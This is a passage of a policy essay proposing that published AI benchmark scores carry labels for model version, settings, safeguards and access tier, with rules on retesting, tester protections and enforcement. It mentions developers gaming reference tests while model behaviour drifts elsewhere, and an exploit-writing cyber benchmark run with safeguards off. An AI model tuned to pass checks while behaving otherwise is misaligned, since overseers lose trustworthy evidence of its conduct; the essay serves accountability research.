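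The agency's staff noted in October that certifiers had reported few failures that year (FCC slides, 2023). Most products may have complied, but a certifier is also likely to miss some differences that a customer would encounter if it re-tests a sample chosen by the manufacturer, in the manufacturer's test mode and at the original laboratory. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents manufacturers, opposed having third parties double-check the certifiers, arguing that this would add cost without improving the existing checks (CTA, 2025). The FCC could test that claim cheaply by sending randomly chosen shop-bought products to different laboratories and comparing their failure rate with the usual one.

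## What could a rule on version and access labels require?

A regulator could require each published score to carry a short label that identifies the version tested, the settings and who could use that version at the time. The idea comes from model numbers in appliance law, and the rule would not need to name any particular AI benchmark.

### Whose scores would need a label?

The simplest rule would apply only to developers. They choose which checkpoint to test and gain the most from a flattering score, and all four disputed launches, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, involved scores that a developer had announced.

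A rule that covered only developers would leave out benchmark organisations and academics, whose scores readers also rely on. An outside tester can record the date, the endpoint and the settings, but usually can't know whether the weights match those the developer later releases. It would make sense for whoever runs the test to describe what they did, and for the developer to confirm whether the tested version is the one on sale. Arena already asks developers for a written confirmation of this kind before it lists an unreleased model.

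For academics, Gringras and Salahshoor would rely on journals and research funders. The funders would make grants conditional on disclosure and provide access to the models. This suits academics better than fines because their usual fault is leaving out a date or setting, and an editor can send a paper back much faster than a regulator can bring a case.

Comparison tables need a separate rule. OpenAI usually takes scores for other companies' models from published leaderboards, according to Forlini. A developer can't know which checkpoint produced a score it took from someone else, so it should be allowed to copy the source's label and write "unknown" where the label is incomplete. It should have to complete the label itself when it runs the test, as OpenAI did with Claude models on the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional.

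The rule also has to define which scores it covers. Covering every public score would leave no loopholes, but the rule would then apply to students' blog posts and engineers' remarks on social media. If the rule covered only marketing, a developer could avoid it by moving a score from its launch page to a technical report, where journalists could still quote it. A rule that covered only safety reports would leave out the coding and mathematics scores that customers use to choose a model.

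The rule would probably work best if it required developers to label any score they publish, in any document, for a model they sell or have announced. They would also have to label any score they use to argue that a model is safe, even if they never release the model. This rule would have covered o3's scores in December 2024, four months before the model's release.

### What should the label contain?

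A rule would need to require at least a snapshot identifier and a test date, because even a specific product name can refer to two models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August 6 update, says that ChatGPT received a new GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled the August version, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the old one, labeled the July version. Adding the month took almost no effort, but the developer documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-5.6-sol`.

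The configuration should include reasoning effort, the harness, tools and any limits on time or turns. A developer that has tested several effort levels could publish all the results. OpenAI did this in its first system card for the GPT-5.6 family, which shows a curve across effort levels instead of a single score.

Besides whether safeguards were on or off, the label should record how the tester counted refusals and what share of answers came from a fallback model. The treatment of refusals can change a score greatly. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports a score of 63.33% for Astra, or 90% if refusals count as correct, a difference of 16 questions. The label should also date the safeguards, because the model version alone doesn't show which rules applied during a test. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they studied ties its usage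 policy to a particular model version.

A label stating the access tier on the test date and any known differences from the released version would have exposed the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. A developer should also disclose how many versions it tried. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI uses where the ordinary model would refuse, scored 0.35. OpenAI put the higher figure in its table and explained the choice in the text, but someone who copied only the table would not know that OpenAI had tested two versions.

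### A label for one score

The label below is for the 11.5% result that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench (June–August 2026). This test gives an AI agent 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent succeeds if it can use a vulnerability to make the browser run code the agent chooses.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | GPT-5.6 Sol |
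| Tester | OpenAI |
| Benchmark | ExploitBench (June–August 2026), internal to OpenAI |
| Products that use this version | The API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, but not ChatGPT Chat |
| Snapshot identifier | Unknown |
| Test date | Unknown |
| Test environment | Unknown (OpenAI's research setup or its API) |
| Reasoning effort | Unknown |
| Turn limit | Unknown (OpenAI mentions only "fewer limits") |
| System prompt, tools and harness | Unknown |
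| Attempts at each vulnerability | Unknown |
| Safeguards | Unknown |
| Refusals and fallback share | Unknown |
| Access tier on the test date | Unknown |
| Known differences from the released version | Unknown |
| Other result for the same model | 5.5%, with a limit of 300 turns |

Eleven of the 16 entries are unknown, and the most important of these is reasoning effort. OpenAI told Forlini that customers couldn't buy the effort level used for the 11.5% score, but this is hard to reconcile with a footnote now on the launch page. In the footnote, OpenAI attributes the lower score of 5.5% to the 300-turn limit, which "real customers using max" would not face, and says the 11.5% came from "similar settings". OpenAI says max is one of the six effort levels it sells for Sol.

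If the 11.5% run used max effort, customers could buy that level, and OpenAI's statement to Forlini was wrong. If it used a higher, internal level, the footnote leaves out the most important difference. If a label had listed the effort level and access tier, readers would have known which was true.

The missing turn limit also makes it hard to judge how much Astra improved on Sol. OpenAI reports a score of 39.0% for Astra on the same test, which is about seven times Sol's lower score of 5.5% but only 3.4 times its higher score of 11.5%. If the labels stated both limits, a reader could compare Astra with the Sol score that was measured under the same conditions.

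Reporting the number of attempts would help readers judge how much chance could have affected the result. With one attempt at each of 20 vulnerabilities, a score could only be a multiple of 5%. The published figures would fit ten attempts at each, with 11 successes out of 200 (5.5%) for the lower score and 23 (11.5%) for the higher one, but OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts were made.

A security team would also need the entry for safeguards. OpenAI turned off Astra's production safeguards for the original ExploitBench, but doesn't say whether it did the same for Sol on the newer test. If it did, an ordinary customer would probably get fewer working exploits from Sol than OpenAI did.

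### When should a change require a new label?

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague legal terms such as "material change". They point out that the European Commission's numerical guide to substantial modifications is based on computing power and mainly covers fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Threshold | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a set of benchmarks move beyond a defined limit, refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
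| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit, for example in their meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer modifies a part of the deployed system, such as the system prompt, a classifier, document retrieval, routing, tool access, the computing budget or the tokenizer | Record the change in a log within a fixed period |

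Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and don't try to settle how much drift should count. A regulator would have to set limits that chance alone rarely crosses. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark, and the regulator uses new questions each time so that developers can't train for them:

*standard error of one score = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 1.8 points*

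*standard error of the difference between two scores = √2 × 1.8 ≈ 2.5 points*

Two tests of an unchanged model would then differ by more than five points in about one of 20 comparisons. A five-point limit would be reasonable for this benchmark, while a two-point limit would cause frequent false alarms. With 2,000 questions, the regulator could halve the limit to 2.5 points.

**A system-prompt edit** always sets off the component trigger, even if the developer only fixes a typing error, and it can also set off the capability trigger. OpenAI's *Model guidance* reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests. If those are relative gains, a score of 60% would rise to between 66% and 69%, exceeding a five-point limit. A new coding label would be justified because the old score would no longer describe the product. But a full safety evaluation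 seems excessive for deleting a few paragraphs of instructions, so a regulator could reserve it for changes in refusals or dangerous abilities.

**A retuned classifier** also sets off the component trigger, and the capability trigger if refusals on the safety tests change enough. OpenAI describes its cyber and biology classifiers for GPT-5.6 as continuously evolving, so the log would grow quickly. A developer shouldn't have to relabel every score after each change, because a stricter biology filter would probably make an old biology score misleading but leave a mathematics score accurate. The developer could re-run only the benchmarks the change is likely to affect.

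**A quantised copy** might not set off any of the three triggers. Abraham and Bucknall's list of components covers the system around the weights, not the weights. Quantisation would therefore count only if it changed the benchmark scores or the answers enough, and at 8 bits per weight it might not. A regulator could easily close this gap by requiring a log entry whenever the hash of the served weights changes. If an outside host made the copy, the host should record it, because the original developer may not know.

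Developers could also learn to pass the reference tests while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the benchmarks or giving qualified outsiders private test prompts, but say neither would fully solve the problem.

### Legal protection for testers

Disclosure rules would be of limited use if providers could forbid outsiders from checking what they disclose. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbour that would legally protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Abraham and Bucknall compare this to existing protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing law.

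The ban on commercial purposes looks too strict, because Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which both tested Claude Fable 5 with fallback on, are companies. A better rule would protect anyone who publishes their methods and results, whoever pays for the work. Testers should also give notice only after collecting the answers, so that the provider can't single out their accounts.

Protection from lawsuits would not stop a provider from closing a tester's account. The safe harbour would need to forbid that too, at least where the tester had followed the rules.

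### How could a regulator enforce the rule?

A public correction log would be the easiest requirement to meet. OpenAI already keeps one for Astra's system card. In an entry for September 22, OpenAI says it revised Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration, but it doesn't give the old scores. The launch page has no log. Its first version gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4. On September 4 the page gave 83%, and OpenAI now gives 87.8% again. A useful log would include the old score, the new score, the date and the reason for the change.

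A log still depends on the developer's honesty. A rule could require developers to file evidence confidentially, such as hashes of the tested weights, the full system prompt and the records of each run, so that the regulator could check the log against it. Confidentiality would protect commercial secrets, but readers would benefit only if the regulator had the staff to examine the files. The rule could follow the example of the safety reports that the EU's AI Office receives.

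Random re-testing can reveal whether the product performs as the label suggests, and would add evidence that rarely exists today. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. A regulator should therefore expect many mismatches with innocent causes, and would need complete labels to identify those causes.

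Even a low rate of re-testing could deter false labels. OpenAI published 40 scores for Astra in its launch tables. If a regulator picked each score with a probability of 5%, the minimum re-testing rate for radio performance in the United States, the chance of picking at least one would be:

*1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%*

At least nine of the 40 come from OpenAI's internal tests, so OpenAI would have to give the regulator the questions. The regulator would also have to act while the model was still on sale.

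Penalties would make the other methods more effective, provided the law carefully defined what counts as a false label. A developer that wrote "unknown" for the snapshot in its own test should face a penalty, since it has that information or ought to have it, but an outside tester could write the same word honestly. Penalties should be much lower for developers that promptly correct their own mistakes, because otherwise they would have a reason to hide those mistakes.

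A sensible rule would combine public logs for all labelled scores, confidential filing for the largest developers, and a few random re-tests. Confidential filing alone would help readers least, because they still couldn't tell which version a score came from.

### Objections to mandatory labels

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object that fixed thresholds would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to change products quietly. They reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under rules for disclosing and re-testing changes. They don't claim that AI carries the same risks, only that such rules can work in industries where technology changes. The objection about quiet changes is weak, because the rule is meant to stop them. The cost of full re-evaluations is a stronger objection and a reason to require them rarely.

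Reuel and colleagues point out that manual forms and checklists are demanding to fill in, duplicate work across teams, and have not been widely adopted. They prefer a permissive standard, in which a partly completed record is still useful, and software that fills in fields from existing sources. Automation is a good way to reduce this work, since the software that runs a test already has the settings and the date. According to Forlini, different teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and send them to a central team, so creating the label automatically during the run would make it less likely to lose details. But a purely permissive standard would let a developer leave out the field that made its score look worse.

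A small developer or an academic could write a short label with the model identifier, date and main settings in minutes. The more expensive requirements, such as repeated evaluations and confidential files, could apply only above a revenue threshold, as some duties in California's AI law do. Gringras and Salahshoor recommend that funders provide access to models, which would help academics with the larger cost of testing current models.

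**Trade secrets.** A snapshot name, a date and an effort level reveal very little about how a model works. Disclosing the full system prompt or harness code may help competitors, and a developer could argue the same about unreleased checkpoints. The developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the sensitive settings and show the settings only to the regulator.

OpenAI already withholds some details of its tests for safety. Its account of how Astra attacked a browser and an operating system leaves out "product names, detailed configurations, and exploit mechanics" because some systems may still be unpatched. This is a good reason to hide the target and the method of attack, but a much weaker reason to hide which snapshot was tested or whether the safeguards were on, which OpenAI disclosed for ExploitBench. A label for a restricted biology or cyber model could give its access tier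 as "vetted partners" without naming the partners.

Gringras and Salahshoor observe that leading developers release new models every few weeks or months. These frequent releases make the version and date on a label more useful to readers. For example, customers who read about "GPT-5.6 Sol" in late August 2026 needed to know which of two models the writer meant. Developers can attach labels without a regulator's approval. If a regulator had to approve each label before publication, it would delay launches or approve labels without reading them.

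An exact identifier could give readers too much confidence in a score. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a fixed setting such as zero temperature reduces variation within one snapshot but doesn't guarantee that the same snapshot stays in service. Even if the snapshot stays, a new classifier or router can change the answers. This is the hardest objection to meet, because no label written at launch can describe later changes. The label should therefore be worded as a record of one past test and link to the log of changes since then. A customer who found 12 changes logged after the test date would have good reason to run a new test, but an empty log would be reassuring only if someone had checked that the provider was recording changes.
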